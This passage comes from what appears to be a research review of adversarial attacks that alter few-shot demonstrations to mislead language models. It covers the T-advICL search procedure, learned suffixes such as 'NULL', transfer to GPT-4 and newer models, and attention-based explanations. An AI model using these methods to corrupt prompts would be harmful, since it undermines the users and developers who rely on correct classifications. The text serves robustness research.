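| TREC | 90.75 | 59.40 | 54.31 | 8.57 |
| RTE | 100.00 | 63.89 | 65.31 | −2.22 |

Most of the effect disappears when the query changes, although a loss of 26 points on DBpedia is still serious. One likely reason is that advICL stops as soon as the answer flips. In the restaurant example, it stopped with "positive" at 0.44 and "negative" at 0.46. The same edits might not flip the answer to a query on which the model started at 0.95.

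The negative value for RTE means that accuracy was slightly higher with the altered demonstrations than with the originals. The edits may still have changed many answers, although Wang and colleagues take negative values to mean that the attack did not transfer at all. For example, a model might get 64 of 100 queries right with the original demonstrations. If the altered ones turn 6 right answers wrong and 7 wrong answers right, accuracy rises to 65%, a relative fall of −1.6%, even though 13 answers changed.

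Such canceling is especially likely with two labels. If edits that turn one "True" into "False" push every query toward "False", they harm the queries whose correct answer is "True" and help the others. The edits can correct many answers when the model is wrong on a third of the queries, but they do mostly harm when it is already right 94% of the time, because few wrong answers are left to correct. This fits the results on SST-2, where the reused edits raised accuracy from 66.60% to 72.02% with one demonstration but lowered it with four or eight, when clean accuracy was much higher. The paper doesn't give the number of altered sets or test queries, so the rise of 1.4 points on RTE could also be due to chance.

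### Fifteen queries instead of one

Transferable-advICL (T-advICL) looks for one set of altered demonstrations that works on many queries. Wang and colleagues took the idea from attacks on image classifiers that add a single pattern to any picture. The procedure is:

1. Draw 15 queries at random from those that the model classifies correctly with the original demonstrations.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Run advICL against the first query, starting from the current demonstrations.
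4. Test the result on all 15 queries. Keep the new demonstrations if accuracy on the whole group falls, and otherwise go back to the previous ones.
5. Do the same for each remaining query, then reshuffle and repeat, for three rounds in all.

For example, suppose the attack on the first query leaves the model right on 12 of the 15. The attacker keeps those edits and builds on them. The attack on the next query succeeds but raises the number of correct answers to 13, so the attacker discards the new edits. The third attack lowers the number to 9, so the attacker keeps its edits. Shuffling makes the search less likely to get stuck with edits that suit only the first few queries.

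T-advICL limits how much each new version of a demonstration can differ from the previous version and from the original. Without the second limit, many small changes could add up to a large one.

T-advICL transferred better than advICL on all four datasets and with one, four and eight demonstrations. With eight, the results in percent were:

| Dataset | advICL, relative fall | T-advICL, relative fall | Accuracy under T-advICL | Accuracy from guessing |
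|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 32.96 | 72.32 | 21.74 | 7.1 |
| SST-2 | 23.80 | 40.95 | 55.30 | 50.0 |
| TREC | 8.57 | 50.08 | 29.65 | 16.7 |
| RTE | −2.22 | 9.66 | 57.72 | 50.0 |

(The last column assumes equally common labels.)

The test queries were new to the attack. One sentence in the paper could mean that they came from the 15 queries used in the search, but the model answered all 15 correctly with the original demonstrations, while its clean accuracy on the test queries was between 59% and 94%.

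The relative fall in accuracy understates how well T-advICL worked on the two-label tasks. Separate edits for each query can lower accuracy to zero, but a shared set that makes the model ignore the query still leaves accuracy at about 50% on these tasks. On SST-2, accuracy could therefore fall by about 44 points before reaching the level of guessing, and it fell by 38, or 88% of that distance. The same calculation gives 80% for DBpedia, 70% for TREC and 44% for RTE. RTE is still the lowest, but it is much less of an outlier than its relative fall of 9.66% suggests. The 50% floor also helps explain why RTE was the easiest dataset to attack one query at a time and the hardest to attack with a shared set.

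Wang and colleagues found that using more queries in the search lowered accuracy further and made the results vary less between sets of demonstrations. More rounds also strengthened the attack, but the gains leveled off at around three, so they chose three rounds to balance effectiveness and efficiency.

This takes considerable computation, but the attacker does it only once. Using fifteen queries over three rounds requires up to 45 searches. With eight 50-word articles, each search takes at most about 2,000 runs of the model, so the total could reach 90,000 runs. Searching separately for each of 1,000 queries could take 2 million.

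With T-advICL, the attacker no longer needs the victim's query, only 15 labeled examples of the task, which are easy to get for film reviews or news topics. But the evidence comes from a single early model, and the new queries came from the same dataset as the 15 examples. Wang and colleagues also had people rate the altered text from advICL but not from T-advICL, so we don't know whether demonstrations that have been through up to 45 searches still look like text with a few typos.

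### Suffixes learned from two reviews

GGI needs even fewer queries. Zhou and colleagues learned their suffixes from two reviews for each sentiment dataset and four articles for AG News, then tested them on 1,000 others. GGI's near-total control of the answers on SST-2 was therefore measured on unseen queries. On AG News with eight demonstrations, GPT2-XL answered "tech" so consistently that it got every article on world news, sports and business wrong.

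GGI's goal is easier in one respect because it pushes the model toward the same answer each time. A suffix that favors "positive" on two reviews is likely to favor it on others. T-advICL tries to make each query's own correct answer less likely, and edits that do this for a positive review may make the correct answer more likely for a negative one. GGI also uses gradients, which T-advICL doesn't.

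One version of the paper includes a control in which the suffixes are random tokens, so they don't depend on any query or search. With these suffixes and eight demonstrations on SST-2, the average of LLaMA-7B's accuracies on positive and negative reviews fell from 88% to 53%. On OPT-6.7B, the same average rose slightly, from 85% to 88%.

That 53% is close to the 55% that T-advICL reached on the same model and dataset. The prompts and edits differed, so this doesn't prove that T-advICL's search was unnecessary. But LLaMA-7B is clearly easy to disturb with text that no search had chosen, and it is the only model on which Wang and colleagues tested transfer between queries. On Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, LLaMA-7B classified only 36.3% of positive and 1.8% of negative reviews correctly when given two demonstrations with random suffixes. Some of its answers may therefore not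 have been labels, as in the ICLPoison tests.

Altered demonstrations can also reduce newer models' accuracy when the alterations aren't tailored to a particular query. Qiu and colleagues tested several generations of models, up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4. In their SST-2 tests, they altered a random selection of the 32 demonstrations and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Accuracy on clean queries fell across model families, sometimes below the model's accuracy with no demonstrations. For math problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are, without changing the answer. The harm was greatest for smaller models, harder tasks and prompts with a larger share of altered demonstrations. These edits are much larger than a few typos, so we can't tell from these results whether T-advICL or GGI would work on the same models.

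### The same suffix on other demonstrations

So far only the query has changed, but a developer can also replace the demonstrations, reuse them for a similar dataset, or rewrite the template.

An attacker can't reuse most typos and word swaps in another demonstration. The edit that turned "River" into "Rievr" requires a text that contains the word "River". A suffix can follow any text, so an attacker could learn it once and attach it to whatever demonstrations a developer uses.

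Zhou and colleagues tested whether the same suffixes work with different demonstrations by attaching them to three sets from SST-2 and three from Rotten Tomatoes. In their example on LLaMA-7B, the suffix "NULL" follows a positive review and "Remove" follows a negative one. The model then calls "the update is dreary and sluggish" positive. They conclude that such suffixes work regardless of the demonstrations.

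Three sets from each dataset are limited evidence for that conclusion. The paper shows the results in a bar chart and describes the success rates as high. If the chart counts every "positive" answer as a success, as the paper appears to do elsewhere, a perfect classifier under no attack would score about 50% on a balanced test, so a bar at 70% would be only about 20 points above that baseline.

### From SST-2 to Rotten Tomatoes

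The same chart covers transfer between datasets. Zhou and colleagues learned suffixes such as "NULL" and "Remove" on Rotten Tomatoes and applied them to SST-2. They also combined demonstrations from one dataset with queries from the other, and again reported high success rates.

SST-2 and the Rotten Tomatoes dataset are very similar. SST-2's sentences come from the collection of Rotten Tomatoes reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005, so the two datasets can even contain the same sentences. In the GGI experiments, they also share an instruction, a template and the labels "positive" and "negative". The test therefore shows that a suffix can work on more film reviews of the same kind. A stronger test would apply the suffix to product reviews or tweets, and an even stronger one would use different label words, because a suffix that favors the word "positive" may do nothing when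 the permitted answers are "good" and "bad".

### New templates and prompt lengths

The second template in the advICL experiments doesn't answer the question of transfer, because the search started afresh on it. He and colleagues did test finished edits under new templates. They prepared ICLPoison's edits with a template that puts an arrow between input and label, then used the same altered demonstrations with a hyphen in place of the arrow, and in the form "Q: input, A: label". These are the accuracies of LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over the study's five datasets:

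| Demonstrations | Arrow (used to prepare the edits) | Hyphen | Q and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.3 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| Synonyms | 16.1 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| Characters | 21.9 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| Suffix | 15.2 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

(The synonym average for the arrow uses the higher of the two figures that the paper prints for Emo.)

The attack was no less effective when the template changed. In 24 of the 30 comparisons between the arrow and a new template, accuracy under attack was slightly lower with the new template. This is surprising, since edits tuned to one template would normally work best with that template.

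These edits may damage the demonstrations in a way that depends little on the template. ICLPoison doesn't aim at a particular answer, so it may depend less on the exact prompt than advICL does. But the accuracies are also far below what guessing would give, as in the main ICLPoison tests, possibly because the model often wrote something that wasn't a label. If so, the results mostly show that the model stopped giving usable answers under all three templates. The templates are also very similar, and none has an instruction or a list of permitted labels, either of which might keep the model answering with labels. A more demanding test would use a template with an instruction and take the most probable label as the answer.

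He and colleagues prepared each demonstration separately, using a dummy query, but also tested prompts with three, five and seven altered demonstrations. Average accuracy with synonym edits was 14%, 16% and 16%, so the edits didn't depend on a particular number of demonstrations. They also didn't depend on which demonstrations appeared together, because each test drew its demonstrations at random from the altered pool.

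### A new order

The random draws also changed the order of the demonstrations, but He and colleagues didn't test order separately. Neither did Wang and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues, though all three papers cite earlier work that found order alone can greatly change a model's accuracy, even when the demonstrations are unaltered.

Reordering the demonstrations probably affects some attacks more than others. ICLPoison prepares each demonstration separately, so a new order should have little effect. advICL and GGI choose their edits using the whole prompt, so an edit that works in the last demonstration may have less effect in the first. BAM-ICL depends on order by design because it assigns its budget by position.

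Testing whether an attack survives reordering would take little compute because it needs no new search for altered demonstrations. Researchers could shuffle each existing set of altered demonstrations 20 times and run the same queries under every order. They would need to do the same with the clean originals to separate any loss of attack strength from the ordinary effect of reordering.

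## Do altered demonstrations prepared on one model work on another?

An attacker who targets a commercial model usually can't compute its gradients and may not see its label probabilities. The attacker can instead prepare the demonstrations on a surrogate model and then use them against the target.

Published results conflict on whether altered demonstrations prepared on one model work on another. Yu and colleagues found that advICL's edits "cannot transfer between models". But Chu and colleagues report that BAM-ICL's altered demonstrations transfer well, and He and colleagues lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10 points with edits prepared on LLaMA-2-7B.

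### Two opposite results

Yu and colleagues tested transfer on RTE with eight demonstrations. They prepared the attacks on LLaMA-2-7B, then ran the resulting prompts on the larger LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and on Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Most of the attacks kept a success rate of 15% to 40% on models of similar size, but advICL did not transfer.

None of the other attacks changes the wording of demonstrations. Three rewrite the query, two swap labels, and one replaces half of the demonstrations with unrelated news text. The paper's conclusion that many attacks transfer between models therefore doesn't apply to the kind of attack discussed here.

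The target models were vulnerable to advICL when attacked directly. Yu and colleagues ran new searches on LLaMA-2-13B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and most of their attacks worked. Vicuna-7B was especially sensitive to advICL. An attacker could therefore find harmful edits for another model by running a new search on it, but not by reusing the edits found on LLaMA-2-7B.

Chu and colleagues prepared BAM-ICL's edits on OPT-1.3B and used them on OPT-13B and LLaMA-2. They report how many points of success the attack lost in the move. The table sets these losses beside the attack's success rate on OPT-1.3B with its largest budget:

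| Dataset | Demonstrations | Success on OPT-1.3B (%) | Points lost on OPT-13B | Points lost on LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4 | 48.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 51.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| AG News | 4 | 25.8 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| AG News | 8 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| OLID | 4 | 36.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| OLID | 8 | 39.2 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

On these figures, the attack kept between 56% and 98% of its success. It always lost less on OPT-13B, which is in the same family as the source model, than on LLaMA-2.

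The paper sets two limits on how far embeddings may move but doesn't state which one applied in the transfer test. Under the smaller limit, BAM-ICL's success rate on AG News was only about 16% before transfer, and the same losses would leave less than half of that.

The baseline for these losses is also unclear. If it is the success rate on OPT-1.3B, then edits prepared on that model succeeded about 47% of the time on OPT-13B with four SST-2 demonstrations, which would be surprising because edits prepared on OPT-13B itself succeeded only 43% of the time. The losses may instead be relative to an attack prepared on the target model, in which case the transferred attack kept at least half of its success at the largest budget.

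### What could explain the difference

One possible explanation is that advICL fits its edits to a single query and stops as soon as the answer flips, while BAM-ICL makes its edits without the victim's query and doesn't stop at the first flip.

An attack that stops as soon as it flips the source model's answer can fail on a model that reacts less strongly to the same edits. Suppose that, with two labels, the source model gives the correct answer a probability of 70%, which is 0.85 in log-odds. advICL finds edits that lower this by 0.9, just enough to flip the answer, and stops. Another model starts at 80%, or 1.4 in log-odds, and the same edits affect it half as much. Its log-odds fall by 0.45 to 0.95, so it still gives the correct answer a probability of 72%. If the attack had continued until the shift on the source model was 3.0, the shift on the second model would have been 1.5, enough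 to flip its answer too.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks that rewrite the query kept part of their effect on other models, even though they also work on one query at a time and stop at the first success.

Another explanation is that advICL's success rate was already low before transfer. Yu and colleagues chose RTE because their attacks were especially damaging on it, but advICL was not. Its success rate on LLaMA-2-7B was 14% with random demonstrations and averaged about 25% with the three retrievers, which supplied the demonstrations in the main transfer test. The attacks on queries and labels averaged about 80% in the same setting, so their 15% to 40% after transfer was roughly a fifth to a half of their original rate.

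If advICL had retained the same proportion, its success rate on the new models would have been about 5% to 12%. RTE has 277 test queries, so that would be a net loss of only 10 to 25 correct answers. At the lower end, it would be hard to tell weak transfer from no transfer.

The edits also differ in whether they change a demonstration's meaning. BAM-ICL sometimes turns a bad review into a good one but keeps the label "negative". The result is a mislabeled example, which could teach any capable model the wrong pattern. Yu and colleagues' label-swapping attack, which creates mislabeled examples directly, also transferred, although less well to models trained to follow instructions. By contrast, a typo that changes LLaMA-2-7B's answer may have no effect on Mistral-7B's.

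The amount of editing also differed. Yu and colleagues tightly limited advICL's edits on RTE, while BAM-ICL could change three tokens in every demonstration, which is a lot in a short film review.

The low starting rate and the reversed meanings seem more convincing explanations than the fit to one query, but no experiment separates them. A direct test would run both attacks on the same source model, targets and datasets, and let advICL continue after the first flip. Human readers could then mark which altered demonstrations still match their labels, and researchers could compare how well those transfer with how well the mislabeled ones do. If BAM-ICL transferred only when the label had become wrong, we would learn little from its success about edits that preserve meaning.

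### From LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4

He and colleagues published the most detailed transfer results. They prepared ICLPoison's edits on LLaMA-2-7B, then tested prompts with five altered demonstrations on seven other models. These are the accuracies averaged over their five datasets, in percent:

| Target model | Clean | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 64.9 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 32.3 |
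| GPT-J-6B | 64.5 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 66.2 | 29.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 68.1 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| MPT-7B | 68.3 | 26.1 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 74.4 |

On the five open models, the transferred edits caused between 70% and 75% of the loss caused by edits prepared on each model itself. All three kinds of edit transferred about equally well. This suggests that an edit doesn't have to change the meaning to transfer, since typos and stray tokens don't usually reverse a review's meaning.

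On SST-2, however, the open models scored between 29% and 41% under attack, again worse than guessing. If they often wrote something other than a label, the attack transferred mostly by making them stop doing the task.

GPT-4's results are easier to interpret because its accuracy stayed well above guessing. The table gives its clean accuracy on each dataset, in percent, and the points it lost with each kind of change:

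| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Lost with random labels | Lost with synonyms | Lost with characters | Lost with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 85.8 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| SST-2 | 95.1 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| Emo | 84.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Poem | 72.4 | 8.6 | 15.7 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| AG News | 90.4 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

On GPT-4, accuracy fell on average by 10.6 points with synonyms, 8.9 with character changes and 11.3 with suffixes. These are relative falls of 10% to 13%, compared with 70% to 79% on LLaMA-2-7B. Even so, GPT-4's error rate on SST-2 rose from about 5% to between 14% and 19%.

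Random labels lowered GPT-4's score by only 4.2 points on average, less than altering the inputs did. Even without CoLA, where the edits can make a label false, the average losses from altered inputs are 9 to 10 points.

He and colleagues describe GPT-4 as particularly susceptible to character changes, but in their results these changes did the least harm on average. They did the most harm on two datasets, by a margin of 0.2 points or less.

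Without a comparison with random edits, we can't tell how much of the harm to GPT-4 came from the search on LLaMA-2-7B and how much from badly damaged examples.

### Attacks on several models are not always transfer

Wang and colleagues attacked three models with advICL, but they searched for new alterations on each one and did not test whether demonstrations altered for one model worked on another. Their transfer experiments reused altered demonstrations with new queries on a single model, LLaMA-7B.

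Chu and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that adversarial examples "transfer well across different models". The name Transferable-advICL may have contributed to the confusion, since "Transferable" refers only to transfer between queries.

GGI's near-total control of several models could also be mistaken for transfer between them, but GGI computed each model's own gradients to attack it. An early version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues lists transfer across language models among its contributions, but the transfer results it then summarizes concern new sets of demonstrations and a second dataset. A later version names only those two kinds of transfer. The models in the paper's main results are all open, which GGI requires because commercial services don't provide gradients.

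Chu and colleagues also tested a more limited kind of transfer. They used an OPT model to learn how to divide BAM-ICL's budget among demonstrations, then used the same shares to attack GPT2-XL. With four demonstrations and one changed token in each, the attack's success rate was 61% on OPT and 51% on GPT2-XL. With three changed tokens in each, it was 93% on both. They transferred only the shares, so the result doesn't show that text altered for OPT would have worked on GPT2-XL. These rates also come from the table that conflicts with the rest of the paper.

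### Do larger models resist better?

Direct attacks on models of the same family give the clearest evidence of how model size affects success. With three demonstrations on SST-2, BAM-ICL succeeded 47% of the time on OPT-1.3B, 42% on OPT-6.7B, 39% on OPT-13B and 37% on OPT-30B. Its success rate fell slowly, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Success also fell with size on AG News and OLID.

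GGI often doesn't reveal differences between small and large models, because it controls both once the prompt has eight altered demonstrations. Weaker attacks show the differences more clearly. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, shared typos completely controlled OPT-2.7B but had little effect on OPT-6.7B.

An earlier version of their paper includes the square attack, which tries new suffix tokens at a random selection of positions and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients. The table gives the share of negative SST-2 reviews that each model still classified correctly, in percent:

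| Model | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 11.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 31.4 | 72.2 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 80.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 |

The smallest model, GPT2-XL, was the easiest to control, but with two or four clean demonstrations it got only about half of these reviews right, while the other two models got 86% or more. Size is clearly not the only factor, since OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B are almost the same size but gave very different results.

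A model's training may matter as much as its size. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, BAM-ICL's success rate was 45% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 43% on LLaMA-2-7B, an older model with about seven times as many parameters.

The transfer experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of model size. Yu and colleagues found that attack success was about 6 points lower on LLaMA-2-70B than on LLaMA-2-13B, and they conclude that larger models tend to be more robust. But they averaged over attacks prepared on LLaMA-2-7B, and advICL did not transfer at all, so the difference mostly reflects attacks that alter queries and labels. The 70B model may also differ more from the 7B model than the 13B model does, which would weaken any transferred attack even if an attack prepared on the 70B model itself would succeed.

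Mixtral-8×7B didn't fit the pattern, since it was at least as easy to attack as the smaller Mistral model. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Yu and colleagues suggest that altered text may cause the model to send tokens to parts less suited to the task, but they didn't test this.

He and colleagues also suggest that models smaller than the surrogate are more vulnerable to transferred edits. Among their open models, the smaller ones tended to be less vulnerable. Pythia-2.8B, the smallest, lost about 33 points on average over the three kinds of edit, while MPT-7B lost 42. Only the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fit the suggestion, but OpenAI hasn't published those models' sizes, and their training also differs from that of the other models. GPT-4's smaller losses could come from its size, its training or how different it is from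 LLaMA-2-7B.

Researchers could separate these causes by attacking a large open model twice, once with edits prepared on a small surrogate and once with edits prepared on the large model itself. If only the second attack worked, the model's apparent resistance would mostly be due to poor transfer.

### Tests on newer models

These are the most recent models for which the studies report attacks that searched for harmful edits:

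| Model | Released | Attack | Model used to prepare the edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | 2023 | ICLPoison | LLaMA-2-7B | Average accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | BAM-ICL | Mistral-7B | 44% success on SST-2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 2024 | GGI | LLaMA3.1-8B | Complete control on SST-2 with eight demonstrations |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2024 | BAM-ICL | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 45% success on SST-2 |
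| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | BAM-ICL | An OPT model | "Similar" success on SST-2, with no figure |

DeepSeek-V3 is by far the largest model here with a published size, at 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. If a small OPT model can produce demonstrations that work equally well on DeepSeek-V3, that is the strongest evidence of transfer in this literature. But Chu and colleagues report this in one sentence, without a success rate, a clean accuracy or a number of queries. Reversed meanings would also affect this result the most, since a strong model should notice that a positive review is labeled "negative" and may infer that the labels are meant to be reversed.

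The table includes no models from 2025 or 2026. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4, but they did not use a search to choose edits for their effect on the model. None of the transfer tests used a Claude or Gemini model, and the newest OpenAI model they used was GPT-4.

The 10-point loss on GPT-4 is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial model. The loss could be smaller, because newer models may be better at ignoring typos and stray tokens. But it could also be larger, because attackers can now replace LLaMA-2-7B with a more capable open surrogate, which might match the target more closely.

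Researchers could check part of this by running existing altered demonstrations on a current model, together with the clean originals and versions with the same number of random edits. With 500 queries, that would take only 1,500 calls for each dataset and kind of edit. A drop in accuracy much larger than the one from random edits would show that the old attacks still transfer. A null result would be less conclusive, because edits prepared on a newer surrogate might still succeed.

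## Why does altering a demonstration change the answer?

Attackers can find harmful edits without knowing why they work, and none of the papers that introduced these attacks traces an altered word through the model to the wrong answer. There are three main explanations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that suffixes divert the model's attention from the query. Qiu and colleagues argue that edited demonstrations shift the evidence from which the model works out what to do. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, describe a conflict between demonstrations that the model settles the wrong way. (Distorted hidden states, the target of ICLPoison, are hardly a separate explanation, since nothing in the prompt can change the answer without changing them.)

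### Attention drawn to a suffix

Attention is the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. A component called an attention head gives each available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then collects information from those tokens in proportion:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is the list of numbers that the head reads from it.

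Zhou and colleagues map the attention weights for LLaMA-7B on an SST-2 prompt, with and without the suffixes "NULL" and "Remove". When the model is about to give the sentiment of the query, the two suffixes have the largest weights. In the appendix, they call this an illustrative example of a possible mechanism, but in the conclusion they state without qualification that the attack works by diverting attention.

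The idea that the suffixes make the model ignore the query would fit with the model answering "positive" to every review, but it doesn't explain why the answer is "positive". A model that only ignored the query would give whichever label it was already most likely to give, so the suffixes must also make the target label more likely.

The attention map is weak evidence of cause. It covers one example on one model, LLaMA-7B, and the paper doesn't state which of the model's 1,024 attention heads it shows or whether it averages over them. There is also no map for a suffix that failed to change the answer. Because attention weights add up to 1, any added text can take weight from the rest of the prompt, and a harmless suffix might take just as much. Even clean demonstrations may do this, as *MateICL* (2025) suggests that adding more of them draws attention away from the query.

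A token with a large weight can also have a small effect, because the effect depends on $v_j$ too. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.40 and pushes toward "positive" with a strength of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a strength of 2. The first contributes 0.04 and the second 0.10, yet the first would be much darker on the map.

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention maps explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed that very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained text classifiers and found that they are only a noisy predictor of a word's importance. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that attention can be informative for some models and datasets, and proposed tests to find out when, such as replacing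 the learned weights with equal ones. Both sides therefore want evidence beyond the map itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that raw weights are insufficient evidence and that researchers need to change a component and observe the effect.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised small language models' attention on function tokens, such as "the", "of" and commas, by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, seemed to harm a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly canceled out. But they used ordinary text and confirmed the increase only over short distances. A suffix that an attacker chose for its effect may behave differently from these function tokens.

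Zhou and colleagues also use attention to explain why clean demonstrations helped more at the start of the prompt than at the end. In their maps, the model attends mostly to the front of the prompt. However, the first few tokens of a prompt tend to attract large attention weights whatever they mean, and Dangal and Shakya measured the same pattern. And when Zhou and colleagues tried the same defense against jailbreaks, clean demonstrations usually worked better at the end, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for the front.

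### Correct demonstrations that still mislead

In the sentiment tests by Qiu and colleagues, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" might become "I can't say...", and its label would change from "positive" to "negative". Every demonstration is still labeled correctly, but the prompt now has many negated sentences, while the queries are ordinary.

They describe the result as a mixture. Let $\mathcal{P}_0$ be the distribution of ordinary demonstrations, $\mathcal{P}_1$ that of edited ones, and $\rho$ the share of demonstrations that are edited. The prompt as a whole then represents

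$$\mathcal{P}_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{P}_0 + \rho\,\mathcal{P}_1$$

With 8 of 32 demonstrations edited, $\rho$ is 0.25, so the evidence is three parts ordinary and one part edited.

On this account, the model uses the mixture to infer a hypothesis $h$ about the task, which includes what the inputs look like and which features matter. Its answer averages over the possible hypotheses:

$$P(y \mid x, D) \approx \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, q(h \mid D)$$

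Here $x$ is the query, $D$ the set of demonstrations, and $q(h \mid D)$ the weight that the demonstrations give to a hypothesis. (The paper uses an integral, but the idea is the same.)

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the task, "read the review normally" and "the answer is the opposite of what the words suggest". For a favorable review, the first gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.10. If the second hypothesis has a weight of 0.2, the probability of "positive" is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$. If edited demonstrations raise that weight to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.44 and the answer changes to "negative".

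A model needn't count every demonstration equally. If $w_i$ is the influence of demonstration $i$, and all the influences add up to 1, the effective share of edited evidence is

$$m = \sum_{i\ \text{edited}} w_i$$

If 8 of 32 demonstrations are edited, $m$ is 0.25 when all demonstrations count equally, 0.40 when each edited one counts twice as much as an unedited one, and 0.14 when each counts half as much.

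Qiu and colleagues then derive when a correct demonstration does harm. Removing an edited demonstration with influence $w$ lowers the effective edited share from $m$ to $(m-w)/(1-w)$, so the demonstration was harmful if a larger edited share means more errors. The derivation is sound but comes close to restating the problem. Nobody has measured the influences, so the formula could be fitted afterwards to almost any effect of size or position. Qiu and colleagues call their account an explanatory abstraction rather than a complete mechanism.

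### What happened on SST-2

In the sentiment tests, every example came with an instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative", and the software let the model output only those labels. Low scores therefore can't come from the model answering with something other than a label, which may have lowered scores in the ICLPoison tests.

These are the average accuracies on unedited queries, in percent. The last column is for a control in which neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", replaced all the demonstration inputs:

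| Model | No demonstrations | 32 clean | Half edited | Three quarters edited | All edited | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
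| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

(The paper's main text gives 96.4% and 98.2% as the starting points for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but its detailed results show that these are the scores without demonstrations.)

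Llama-2-7B lost 43 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 33, while the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models barely changed. Size helps, but not consistently. Llama-2-70B lost 12 points while the much smaller Llama-2-13B lost 3, and Qwen3.5-9B did no better than Qwen3.5-2B.

Most of the damage came when few or no clean demonstrations were left. Editing the first half lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 5 points, and editing the last quarter lowered it by 23. This fits the account if answers change only once the wrong hypothesis has enough weight.

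On most models, the neutral sentences did much less harm than the edited demonstrations, so the edits usually did more than make the demonstrations useless. However, neutral sentences hurt Llama-2-13B slightly more than edited demonstrations did, and Llama-2-7B still lost 14 points when neutral sentences replaced every review.

The test set also seems to be small and easy. Every score without demonstrations is a multiple of 1/110, which is consistent with a test set of 110 sentences, and several models already scored 100%.

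These edits reverse a sentence's sentiment, so the results don't show that a typo such as "kidn" shifts the evidence in the same way. The edited sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals, so, as with BAM-ICL, a high similarity score did not mean that the meaning was preserved.

### Editing the query to match

If the harm comes from a mismatch between demonstrations and query, edited demonstrations should help with queries edited in the same way. Qiu and colleagues tested this. These are some of the accuracies on edited queries, in percent:

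| Model | No demonstrations | All demonstrations clean | All demonstrations edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

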